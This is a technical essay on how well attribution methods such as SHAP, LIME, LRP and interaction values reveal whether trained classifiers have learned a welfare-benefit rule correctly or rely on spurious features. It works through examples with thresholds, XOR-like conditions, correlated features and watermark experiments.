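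When ineligible applicants could fail several conditions, as in type A data, the network with one hidden layer classified 98.57% of ordinary test cases correctly. It got about 98% right on the test sets for the two simplest conditions, but only 63% for nationality and residence and 69% for hours and rate. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Yet the SHAP summary showed the network using every relevant feature, which Rijsbosch describes as the result one would wish to see, although the features in the more complicated conditions had smaller scores than the others. This was the second set of rules in which SHAP missed the problem, and again the network had partly learned the conditions in question.

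Rijsbosch also trained a network on applicants who failed exactly one condition. Its accuracy rose to 91% on nationality and residence and to 95% on hours and rate, and the noise features lost influence. But in the plot, the network seemed to hardly use the number of childcare hours or whether the applicant works, although it got about 95% right on both conditions that involve these features. It probably made little use of the work feature because applicants without work have no working hours in Rijsbosch's generated data, so the network can tell from the hours alone. Anyone who judged the two networks by whether every relevant feature appeared in the plot would have preferred the one with the less sound rationale.

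The Groningen group's later work has focused on using specially designed data to find and repair unsound rationales, as Steging and colleagues did in 2023 for their cases on the right to a fair trial. According to Verheij, Steging defended his dissertation, *Designing Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024. Its subtitle refers to "hybrid approaches", the group's term for combining expert knowledge with learning from data.

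### Agreement between SHAP and LIME

Steging and colleagues used both SHAP and LIME so that their findings would not depend on the peculiarities of one method. None of the 120 LIME explanations contradicted the SHAP results, which makes it less likely that the scores were an artefact of either method. However, they compared the explanations only by inspection and report no measure of how closely the two methods agreed.

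Agreement between SHAP and LIME is evidence about what the network does, but not evidence that the network does the right thing, because neither method has access to the intended rule. If a network has learned a wrong rule, two accurate methods should agree about it. In the earlier bank example, the correct and faulty rules gave identical Shapley values, so a second exact method would have confirmed the scores without revealing the error.

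SHAP and LIME are also less independent than they might seem. Both explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from single features, and both work by changing a case's features and observing the output. Kernel SHAP is the same kind of regression as LIME, with different weights. Neither method gives a separate score to an effect that comes from combining two features, such as the distance condition, so both have to spread it over the features involved.

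On other models, attribution methods often disagree, as in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, where the median rank correlation was below 0.5. That may seem hard to square with the harmony between SHAP and LIME on the welfare benefit, but the two findings measure different things. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on which 12 of 64 features belong at the top, while their orderings within the top 12 and within the other 52 are unrelated. The variance of the ranks 1 to 64 is 341.25, and the division into two groups accounts for 156 of it. The expected rank correlation between the two lists is then

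$$\rho = \frac{156}{341.25} \approx 0.46.$$

SHAP and LIME agree completely by the standard that Steging and colleagues applied, which was whether the relevant features score high and the noise features low. By rank correlation, they would look like a typical case of disagreement. The first kind of agreement may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which features a network uses at all, but an auditor who wants to tell an applicant which fact counted most against them also needs the methods to agree on how the features rank.

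Disagreement between two methods also does not show that a network is faulty, because they can divide the credit differently whether or not the network has learned the right rule. Shapley values and integrated gradients do this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Users' preferences may not settle the disagreement. Steging and colleagues cite a study in which lawyers gave similar grades to LIME and SHAP explanations of a legal text classifier.

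## What a low score shows about a missing feature

Steging and colleagues concluded that the small type A network had not learned the rule, because the rule needs distance and distance scored no higher than noise. This conclusion follows only if distance would have scored clearly higher on the same cases in a network that had learned the rule. A needed feature can score low even in a sound model if it rarely changes the outcome, if another feature carries the same information, if the estimate is too rough, or if the method fails to detect the feature.

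The baseline can cause the last of these problems. Eligible applicants for the welfare benefit must not be absent from the UK, so their absence feature is always 0. With a baseline of all zeros, absence never differs from the baseline for these applicants, and its Shapley value is 0 even in a perfect network. (Bilodeau and colleagues prove more general results about scores that fail to reveal a dependence.) *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this baseline problem, using networks with hand-chosen weights. One network's output depends on a feature being zero, as a patient's risk would depend on a heart rate of zero. Because these networks follow a known rule exactly, a score that is wrongly low must come from the attribution method.

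### Gender in a perfectly sound model

Gender is a needed feature that rarely changes the outcome. Suppose pensionable age is the only condition, ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of applicants are women. A sound model outputs 1 for women aged 60 or over and men aged 65 or over, and 0 for everyone else. It accepts 40% of women, 35% of men and 37.5% of all applicants.

For a woman of 62, revealing gender first raises the expected output by 0.025, from 0.375 to 0.40. If age is revealed first, the expected output is 0.5, because half of the applicants aged 62 are women, and revealing gender then adds 0.5. Her gender score is the average of 0.025 and 0.5, or 0.2625. For a woman of 30 or 80, age alone determines the output, so gender adds nothing when it is revealed second, and her gender score is 0.0125. Men's gender scores are the same size but negative.

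| Age | Share of applicants | Size of gender score | Age score, women | Age score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 60% | 0.0125 | −0.3875 | −0.3625 |
| 60 to 65 | 5% | 0.2625 | 0.3625 | −0.1125 |
| 65 and over | 35% | 0.0125 | 0.6125 | 0.6375 |

The global importance of gender is therefore

$$0.95 \times 0.0125 + 0.05 \times 0.2625 = 0.025,$$

while the same average for age is about 0.456, or 18 times as much.

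An unsound model that ignores gender and grants everyone a pension at 60 is wrong about men between 60 and 65, who make up 2.5% of applicants. Gender scores 0 and age scores 0.48. On a bar plot, both models have a long bar for age and almost nothing for gender, so a low gender score is consistent with either.

An auditor can easily tell the two models apart by explaining only their predictions for applicants between 60 and 65. In that group, gender scores 0.2625 in the sound model, slightly more than age at 0.2375, and still 0 in the unsound one. An auditor who reads explanations for only ten random applicants has a 60% chance of seeing nobody in that age range.

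### A reference rule and a noise floor

An auditor who knows the intended rule can write it as a program and run SHAP on it with the same cases, baseline and settings used for the trained network. This gives a reference score for each feature. In the pension example, the reference score for gender is 0.025, so a network's score of 0.024 is no reason to suspect that gender is missing. The auditor needs the full rule, because a list of the relevant features does not determine how high each should score.

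The auditor also needs to know what an irrelevant feature scores. Trained networks usually give noise features a small influence, so these features score above zero, and the range of their scores forms a noise floor. If a network treated gender exactly like one of the welfare benefit's 52 noise features, gender would have a 1 in 53 chance, or about 2%, of scoring above all of them, because each of the 53 features would be equally likely to rank first. This comparison is fair only if the noise features take similar values to the feature being tested, since a yes-no feature and a wide-ranging number can score differently just because their values do.

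A low score is good evidence of a missing feature when the reference is well above the noise floor and the network's score is not. If the reference is within the noise, a low score doesn't show whether the feature is missing, and the auditor needs different cases. A score between the noise and the reference suggests that the network uses the feature less than the rule does.

Steging and colleagues informally allowed for the scores the rule itself would produce. They did not count gender's low score against the small type B network, but suggested that a low score for age might help explain why the network had not learned the conditions perfectly. The pension calculation supports treating the two features differently, but a proper reference for that network would have to include all six conditions.

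Even with a reference, a gap can have two causes. Write $I_j(r)$ for feature $j$'s importance under the intended rule, $I_j(f)$ for its importance in the trained model, and $\hat I_j(f)$ for the auditor's estimate of the latter. Then

$$I_j(r) - \hat I_j(f) = \bigl[I_j(r) - I_j(f)\bigr] + \bigl[I_j(f) - \hat I_j(f)\bigr].$$

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) makes the same split for importance measures based on prediction error, calling the first part model error and the second estimation error. A missing feature shows up as model error, but the auditor observes only the sum of the two errors.

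Part of the estimation error comes from the choice of cases and shrinks as more cases are used. With 500 random applicants, the standard error of gender's score in the pension example is about 0.0024, a tenth of the score. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for a related measure. In a simulation with 500 cases and independent features, its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% and 91% of the time for the two irrelevant features. When the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between two correlated features, the percentages for those correlated features fell to 80% and 88%.

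### Correlated features

When features correlate, an unused feature's score depends on how SHAP fills in the unknown values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example in which a model outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, but $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half.

Interventional Shapley values, which most SHAP software computes, fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. This breaks the correlation, whereas conditional Shapley values, which follow Lundberg and Lee's definition, preserve it. When both features are 1, the expected outputs are as follows.

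| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **1/2 and 0** | **1/4 and 1/4** |

Under the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets half the credit although the model never uses it. An inexact copy can also get credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a copy that agrees with $x_1$ with probability $p$. When both features are 1, the conditional score of $x_2$ is $(2p-1)/4$, or 0.2 for $p = 0.9$, while the interventional score is still 0.

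For the welfare benefit, conditional Shapley values could therefore hide the fact that a network ignores a feature. Half of the type A cases are eligible by design, so about 76% of the applicants aged 65 or over are eligible. A network could ignore age and still classify nearly all of these cases correctly using the other conditions. Its average output would then be about 0.5 overall and about 0.76 for applicants aged 65 or over. Conditional Shapley values would credit age with part of this difference, so the masking that let the network ignore age would also make it look as if the network used age.

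Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional values are the right choice because the question is how the model's output responds to its inputs, regardless of how those inputs are related in the world. They therefore consider the software's shortcut more correct than the definition it was meant to approximate.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that interventional values require the model's output on feature combinations unlike the training data. In the copy example, SHAP has to evaluate the model at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which never occurs. Models that output $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average make identical predictions on every real case but have different interventional scores. Conditional values are the same for all three models, but calculating them requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

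*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose, and finds that credit-risk modelling and biological discovery call for different versions. Someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease may not mind if correlated measurements share credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that such sharing can reveal hidden dependencies. An auditor looking for a missing feature is asking about the model and should use interventional values, which are also much simpler to estimate.

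Even a correct interventional score of 0 does not necessarily mean the model's rationale is unsound, because the model may get the same information from another feature, as Rijsbosch's childcare network probably did with working hours. Chance may also determine which of two similar features a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 50 models trained on a breast cancer data set. For four pairs of features with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, the order flipped between models 28% to 48% of the time, compared with 50% if the order were random. Scoring correlated features as a group avoids this problem. In the copy example, the pair scores 1/2 in both versions. But if the correlation might not hold in future cases, the auditor still needs to know which feature the model uses.

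### How often relevant features rank too low

Several benchmarks measure how often attribution methods miss features that are known to be relevant. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out that a benchmark can take its correct answer from the rule that generated the data or from the behaviour of the trained model. If the benchmark uses the rule, a relevant feature may rank low because the method failed or because the model never learned to use the feature.

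Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, used the rule to generate datasets of 1,000 cases, with two to six relevant features and a growing number of random ones, up to 2,048 features in total. In the RING data, a case is positive if two features place it on a ring. In the XOR data, it is positive if exactly one of two features is above its midpoint, which is the same kind of interaction as the distance condition. SUM adds two features whose sum matters. The table gives the average percentage of relevant features ranked in the top *k*, where *k* is the number of relevant features. The "Chance" column gives the expected result of a random ranking.

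| Data | Relevant features | Chance | Shapley values, neural network | Integrated gradients, neural network | TreeSHAP, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 2 | 18 | 23.5 | 24.2 | 100 |
| XOR | 2 | 18 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 40.2 |
| RING+XOR | 4 | 20 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 81.7 |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 6 | 25 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.3 |

On RING, the Shapley values for the neural networks were barely better than chance. But once there were more than 32 features, the networks' predictions were also close to chance, so many of the low scores were probably correct. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, learned the ring, and TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, found both features every time. The forests did worse on XOR because a tree splits on one feature at a time, and neither XOR feature helps alone.

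In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested networks that had learned more of the rule. Each task had 20 features, of which five or six were relevant. For every correctly classified case, Katakam took the features with the highest true attributions and counted how many were among the same number of top-ranked features in each method's list. SHAP found 80% of them on a linear task, 52% on a nonlinear task and 48% on a task based on interactions. LIME found 92%, 42% and 37%. Random choice would find 25% to 30%.

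The low figures on the last two tasks probably overstate the failure. Each class has its own formula, which uses only two to four of the relevant features. If Katakam took the true attributions from the formula for the case's class, as on the linear task, some of the five or six features ranked highest would have a true attribution of zero, and even a perfect method could miss them. The networks also classified every training case correctly but only about 85% of test cases, so they had memorised random errors in the training labels and may really have used noise features to do it. Katakam's own attribution method came first on most measures, but it also found only about half of the features on these two tasks.

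Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared six models using the same importance method, a version of Shapley values that divides the reduction in prediction error among the features. In their simulations with ten features, the outcome sometimes depended only on products of features. The method correctly identified 92% to 96% of the features that mattered for four of the models, but only 36% for an elastic net, a form of linear regression. A linear model cannot represent a product of two features, so most of the elastic net's low scores reflect what it had failed to learn.

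## Why a high score does not show correct use

A high importance score shows that a model's output changes considerably when a feature changes. The intended rule also specifies the direction of that change, the feature value at which it happens, and how it depends on other features. The network trained on 50,000 type A cases used the right features incorrectly, but its bar plot looked sound.

A bar plot of Shapley value sizes does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. Suppose the rule outputs 0 or 1 and a model always outputs the opposite. Every Shapley value keeps its size but changes its sign, so the model has the same bar plot as the rule even though it is wrong about every applicant.

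### Three rules with the same two bars

The distance condition shows how much a pair of bars can hide. Steging and colleagues describe it as a variation of XOR. Code patient type as 0 for an in-patient and 1 for an out-patient, and distance as 0 for under 50 miles and 1 for 50 miles or more. Assume that the two features are independent and that each value is equally likely. The condition then holds when the two codes are equal. Compare three models:

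- The correct rule outputs 1 when the codes are equal and 0 otherwise.
- The opposite rule outputs 1 when the codes differ and 0 otherwise.
- The additive score is (type + distance)/2.

Take an applicant at (1, 1), who lives far from the hospital and whose husband is an out-patient. The expected outputs are as follows.

| Known features | Correct | Opposite | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
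| Type | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Distance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the correct rule, patient type adds 0 if it is revealed first, because the distance is still equally likely to match it or not. If it is revealed second, it adds 1/2. Its Shapley value is the average, 1/4. Under the opposite rule, it adds 0 if revealed first and −1/2 if revealed second, which averages to −1/4. Under the additive score, it adds 1/4 in either order. Distance gets the same Shapley value as patient type in each model, because the two features have the same role.

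The same calculation for all four combinations gives the table below. Each cell shows the output, followed by the scores of type and distance.

| Type, distance | Correct | Opposite | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 0, 1 | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25, +0.25) |
| 1, 0 | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0.5 (+0.25, −0.25) |
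| 1, 1 | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) |
| **Mean absolute scores** | **0.25, 0.25** | **0.25, 0.25** | **0.25, 0.25** |
| **Right decisions** | **4 of 4** | **0 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

The last row assumes that an applicant qualifies when the output is above 0.5. The additive model then accepts only (1, 1) and wrongly refuses (0, 0), the spouse who lives near an in-patient. An auditor would see two bars of length 0.25 in each of the three bar plots.

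The bars match because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved. The correct rule consists entirely of such an interaction. Neither feature moves the expected output alone, but together they move it by 1/2, so each receives 1/4. Two features that each contributed 1/4 independently would receive the same scores.

In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), a tree-based classifier trained on XOR had a SHAP importance of 3.19 for each input. The equal scores are fair because the inputs matter equally, but the negated model would have the same scores. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that an equal split also doesn't show how each input enters a product. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, each gets half the credit for $x_1 x_2^2$, just as it would for $x_1 x_2$, although $x_2$ is squared in the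 first product. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that such cases make Shapley values conceptually limited for non-additive models, even when the features are independent.

An ordinary accuracy test would expose both faulty models because they refuse many eligible applicants, but it would probably not expose a more lenient one. Suppose a model treats the distance condition as failed only at (0, 1), when an in-patient's spouse lives far away. It gets three of the four combinations right but wrongly accepts (1, 0), when an out-patient's spouse lives nearby. In table order, the scores are −0.125, −0.375, +0.125 and +0.375 for type, and +0.375, −0.375, +0.125 and −0.125 for distance. Both features again have a mean absolute score of 0.25.

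If this model applied the other five conditions perfectly, it would hardly ever be wrong on type A data. About one case in 24 is an applicant designed to live too near an out-patient, and only about 0.5% of those applicants meet all the other conditions. The model would classify about 99.98% of type A cases correctly, but only 75% of the Patient-Distance test set. (The bars are exactly equal only for the distance condition on its own. In the full benefit they would differ somewhat, because the lenient condition also changes how often the others decide the outcome.)

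### Thresholds

A single feature can have the right score with the wrong threshold. Let a model accept everyone aged at least $a$, let ages be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let $p$ be the share of applicants above the threshold. The average output is $p$. Age is the only feature, so it receives the whole difference between an applicant's output and the average. That is $1-p$ for those accepted and $-p$ for those refused. Its global importance is

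$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p).$$

| Threshold | Share accepted | Score if accepted | Score if refused | Global importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0.480 |
| 45 | 0.55 | +0.45 | −0.55 | 0.495 |
| 50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.500 |
| 60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0.480 |
| 65 | 0.35 | +0.65 | −0.35 | 0.455 |

The correct threshold for women is 60. A model that uses 40 produces the same importance score, 0.48, although it is wrong about everyone between 40 and 60, a fifth of all applicants. Even an auditor who had computed the reference score from the intended rule would find a perfect match.

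Bench-Capon's networks learned thresholds of about 45 for women and 50 for men from type B data. In this simplified setting, those thresholds raise the importance of age from 0.48 to 0.495 for women and from 0.455 to 0.5 for men. The importance is greatest when the threshold divides the applicants in half, regardless of the correct threshold, so a worse threshold can give age a higher score.

The two thresholds that tie at 0.48 would get different scores on a different set of cases. If ages ran evenly from 50 to 100, in both the explained cases and the baseline data, a threshold of 60 would accept 80% of applicants and have an importance of 0.32, while a threshold of 40 would accept everyone and score 0. But an auditor would choose that age range only after learning where the threshold should be.

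### What the signs add

Explanations of single cases keep the signs that bar plots discard. These signs distinguish the correct rule from its opposite for every applicant, because the two rules' attributions always have opposite signs. They distinguish the correct rule from the additive score only for some applicants. At (1, 1), type and distance get +0.25 each under both models, but at (0, 0) they get +0.25 each under the correct rule and −0.25 each under the additive score.

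An auditor therefore cannot tell which of these two models is in use by examining someone who lives 70 miles away and whose spouse is an out-patient. Someone who lives 20 miles away and whose spouse is an in-patient would reveal the difference, provided the auditor knows that this person meets the condition. But an auditor who knows that can also see, without any attribution, that the model outputs 0 where it should output 1. Under the correct rule and its opposite, each feature's score is always half the difference between the output and 1/2, so the scores contain no information beyond the output.

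The signs of attribution scores can also mislead an auditor who knows the rule only roughly. Under the correct rule, a distance of 70 miles scores −0.25 for some applicants and +0.25 for others. An auditor who expects a long distance to count against every applicant, as it does for the spouses of in-patients, might mistake the difference for a fault.

### What a dependence plot reveals

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the dependence plot, which lets SHAP users go beyond bar charts and single cases by showing one feature's scores over a whole dataset. The *scatter plot* page in SHAP's documentation explains how to read it. Each dot is one case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If dots at the same horizontal position are at different heights, the feature interacts with another. Colouring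 the dots by a second feature can show which one.

This solves the threshold problem for a reader who knows the rule. In the example with ages from 0 to 100, the dots for a correct model of women's pension age jump from −0.4 to +0.6 at 60. For a model with a threshold of 45, they jump from −0.55 to +0.45 at 45. The two models' bars are almost the same length, but their plots are easy to tell apart.

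Without colour, the plot for the distance condition is identical for the correct rule and its opposite, with half the dots at +0.25 and half at −0.25 at each distance. Colouring the dots by patient type gives the following pattern.

| Model | In-patients, near to far | Out-patients, near to far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | falls from +0.25 to −0.25 | rises from −0.25 to +0.25 |
| Opposite | rises from −0.25 to +0.25 | falls from +0.25 to −0.25 |
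| Additive | rises from −0.25 to +0.25 | rises from −0.25 to +0.25 |

The two colours cross one way for the correct rule and the other way for its opposite, and they lie on top of each other for the additive score.

When distance is measured in miles, the plot can also show finer errors. Suppose a model accepts spouses of in-patients who live less than 50 miles away and spouses of out-patients who live at least 40 miles away, much as Bench-Capon's retrained network did. The mean absolute scores are about 0.27 for distance and 0.23 for patient type, close to the correct 0.25 for each. In the coloured plot, however, the distance scores between 40 and 50 miles are positive for both groups, at 0.475 for in-patients and 0.425 for out-patients. Under the correct rule, the two groups never have positive scores at the same distance.

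### Interaction values

A more direct remedy is to give the interaction its own number. *Explainable AI for Trees* objects that one number per feature combines the feature's main effect, which it has regardless of the others, with its interaction effects. The alternative is a table of scores, with main effects on the diagonal and an interaction value for every pair elsewhere. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states the underlying measure, the Shapley interaction index, which for features $i$ and $j$ in a model with $d$ features is

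$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),$$

where

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The second formula compares the effect of adding both features with the sum of their separate effects. With only two features, $S$ is empty and its weight is 1. At (1, 1), the values for the three models are:

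- correct rule: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = +1/2;
- opposite rule: 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = −1/2;
- additive score: 1 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 0.

SHAP's version splits each interaction value equally between the two features, as the formulas in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) show. A feature's main effect is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its share of each interaction. At (1, 1), patient type has a SHAP value of 1/4 under both the correct rule and the additive score. That 1/4 is entirely interaction share under the correct rule and entirely main effect under the additive score, so this breakdown distinguishes the two.

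Interaction values no longer distinguish the correct rule from its opposite if an auditor averages their absolute values. The correct rule has an interaction of +1/2 when the codes are equal and −1/2 when they differ, and its opposite has the reverse, so the mean absolute interaction is 1/2 for both. The lenient model's interactions have the same signs as the correct rule's but are half as large, at +1/4 and −1/4. An auditor would need the reference value of 1/2 to notice that they are too weak.

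The sign of an interaction is also a limited guide to the rule. *TN-SHAP-G* interprets a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. But at (1, 0) the correct rule has an interaction of −1/2, even though neither feature duplicates the other.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two examples in which documents affect the outcome differently but have the same interaction value. Suppose each applicant has a 1/2 chance of having each of two documents, independently. One benefit requires either document, and the applicant has both. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. Another benefit requires both documents, and the applicant has only the first. The interaction is 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4. The second document is unnecessary in the first case, while in the second case its absence makes the other document useless.

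Oh also tested interaction methods on models trained on functions with known interactions, including XOR. The models were random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks with eight input features. For each case, Oh ranked the 28 pairs of features and counted how many true pairs appeared among the top *k*, where *k* is the number of true pairs. k-SII, a method based on the Shapley interaction index, found 94% to 95% of the true pairs, and a method that computes interactions exactly in tree models found 91%. Finding which features interact is therefore quite feasible in small models that have learned the function well.

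Identifying how features interact was harder. Oh used the signs and sizes of a feature's own effect and its interaction to decide whether other features amplified its effect, reversed it, made it unnecessary or switched it off. This method classified nearly all the amplified and reversed cases correctly but never distinguished an unnecessary feature from one that was switched off. Overall accuracy was about 50%, but it rose to between 91% and 94% when Oh also supplied the interacting partner's identity and the sign of its effect. A version that used the combined score of all the other features, which did not require identifying the partner, reached 84% to 91% with k-SII. Shapley-type scores contained the information needed to classify the interactions, but an interaction value alone did not.

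On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. In 45% to 57% of these pairs, depending on the dataset, the two features received different labels for how they acted. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines. Its effect was almost the same with or without the other features in one wine, but the other features amplified it in the second. The labels come from Oh's own method, with no independent truth to check them against, and Oh kept only the clearest quarter of them. The experiments measure how well the methods describe a model, but they don't test whether the labels help anyone find a wrong rule.

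### What the reader must already know

To use these displays on the welfare benefit, an auditor first has to choose a pair of features. The 64 features form 2,016 pairs. If no features interacted and the auditor tested every pair at the 5% significance level, about 100 would appear to interact by chance. *CLE-SH* (2024), which describes a package for reporting SHAP results, lists the number of combinations and the inconvenience of examining each plot by hand as limits on this kind of analysis.

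SHAP can automatically colour a dependence plot by the feature that seems to interact most with the one plotted, and *Scatter Plot* in shapiq, a package for interaction values, shows the strongest interaction by default. If a network had learned the distance condition, such a tool might well select patient type automatically. But SHAP's choice is rough because, according to its documentation, the function only bins one feature's scores along that feature's values. The documentation refers users who want true interaction values to an option in XGBoost, a tree-based system.

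Exact interaction values, like exact Shapley values, are infeasible to compute for a general network of this size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) evaluates every set of features only for problems with up to 25 features. Larger models allow estimates. In Oh's comparison, the two established methods recovered about 80% of the five interacting pairs hidden among 50 features.

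A greater difficulty is that these tools rank the interactions a network has, while the fault may be an interaction it lacks. If a network only adds the effects of patient type and distance, patient type does not stand out in the distance plot, and the software will probably colour the plot by some other feature. There will be other interactions to find. The correct rule requires all six conditions to hold at once, so each of the 66 pairs of its 12 relevant features interacts. For instance, being the patient's spouse matters only if the person also has little enough capital. An auditor who sees several strong interactions has no reason to notice that the one between distance and patient type is absent, unless they know the rule requires it.

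In the raw weights of Bench-Capon's retrained network, gender did not appear more important than some of the noise features. Because he knew the rule, he plotted age separately for men and women and found gender's effect. He concluded that when features matter in combination, it is far from clear how to determine which ones to combine, or in what way.

After finding the right plot, the auditor still has to interpret it, which is difficult even for specialists. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for displaying interactions and reports a user study in which every participant had a lot of experience with machine learning. They found the display of interaction effects the hardest part.

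Telling an error from a correct pattern also requires knowledge of the subject. SHAP's documentation includes a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The model's dependence plot for age, coloured by education, shows that it gives highly educated 20-year-olds a lower chance of earning that much than 20-year-olds with little education. The plot would look the same whether this is a fault in the model or a correct pattern, which could arise because many of the highly educated 20-year-olds are still studying.

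Oh's study has an example where outside knowledge was available. In a model of medical insurance charges, the interaction effect of smoking changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Among the smokers whose predictions Oh examined, other features increased the effect of smoking by an average of $7,198 for those with an index of 30 or more and reduced it by an average of $8,804 for those below 30. Oh found this plausible because analysts of the dataset commonly include an interaction between smoking and obesity, which doctors define as an index of 30 or more. Without that definition, a change of sign at 25 would have looked just as convincing.

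## Detecting reliance on features that should not matter

A spurious feature should be easier to catch than a misused one. The model should not use a spurious feature at all, so the auditor does not need to know the right way to use it. A clearly high attribution score is enough to raise suspicion, as it was when LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Most research on detecting spurious features concerns images, for which attribution methods score every pixel and display the scores as a heatmap.

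### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a deep neural network with a model that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse" and "car".

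To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output backwards through its layers until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

LRP highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector model it highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were characteristic of horse pictures.

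Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". LRP helped identify the tag as something to test, but the edits show that the Fisher vector model relied on it, whether or not LRP is a good method.

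This kind of error is called a Clever Hans effect, after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

People can also miss a spurious feature that is present in the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and found nothing wrong with how it handled aeroplanes. They then used software to group heatmaps with similar patterns. One group showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

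We cannot tell from these examples how often attribution methods miss a spurious feature or raise a false alarm, because nobody knows every shortcut available in a real collection of photographs. Later researchers therefore planted spurious features themselves.

### Making a model use a known feature

A model may ignore a watermark added to one class of pictures and recognise the objects instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this by making the objects useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with random ones, and then altered every picture whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. Because the birds are now unrelated to the labels, a model that does much better than 50% must be using the alteration.

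They trained 100 networks in this way, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, and changes to brightness, hue or pixel noise. About 70% of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95%. In those networks, almost all of the attribution should fall within the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested, which included LIME and the plain gradient. It placed 69% of the attribution in the altered regions, which covered 40% of the picture on average, so random scores would have placed 40% there.

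SHAP's performance also depended on the alteration. Its score for a watermark rose consistently as networks learned to rely on the watermark, but no other combination of method and alteration showed such a clear trend. SHAP scored larger watermarks higher than small ones even though the networks relied on both. It was less effective on features that are hard to see, which are the ones an auditor needs the most help with.

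The methods also did worse when the watermark was absent. A network can classify a picture as negative because the watermark is missing, and the attribution should then highlight the place where it would have been. LIME can easily measure the effect of a watermark by hiding it, but it cannot add one that is missing. Someone who looked only at negative pictures could therefore misunderstand what the network was doing.

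Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, using attention weights. These weights set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text, and people sometimes read them as importance scores. The reviews had random labels, and the only clue to a review's label was that positive reviews used "the" for every article and negative ones used "a". The network was over 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights barely singled them out.

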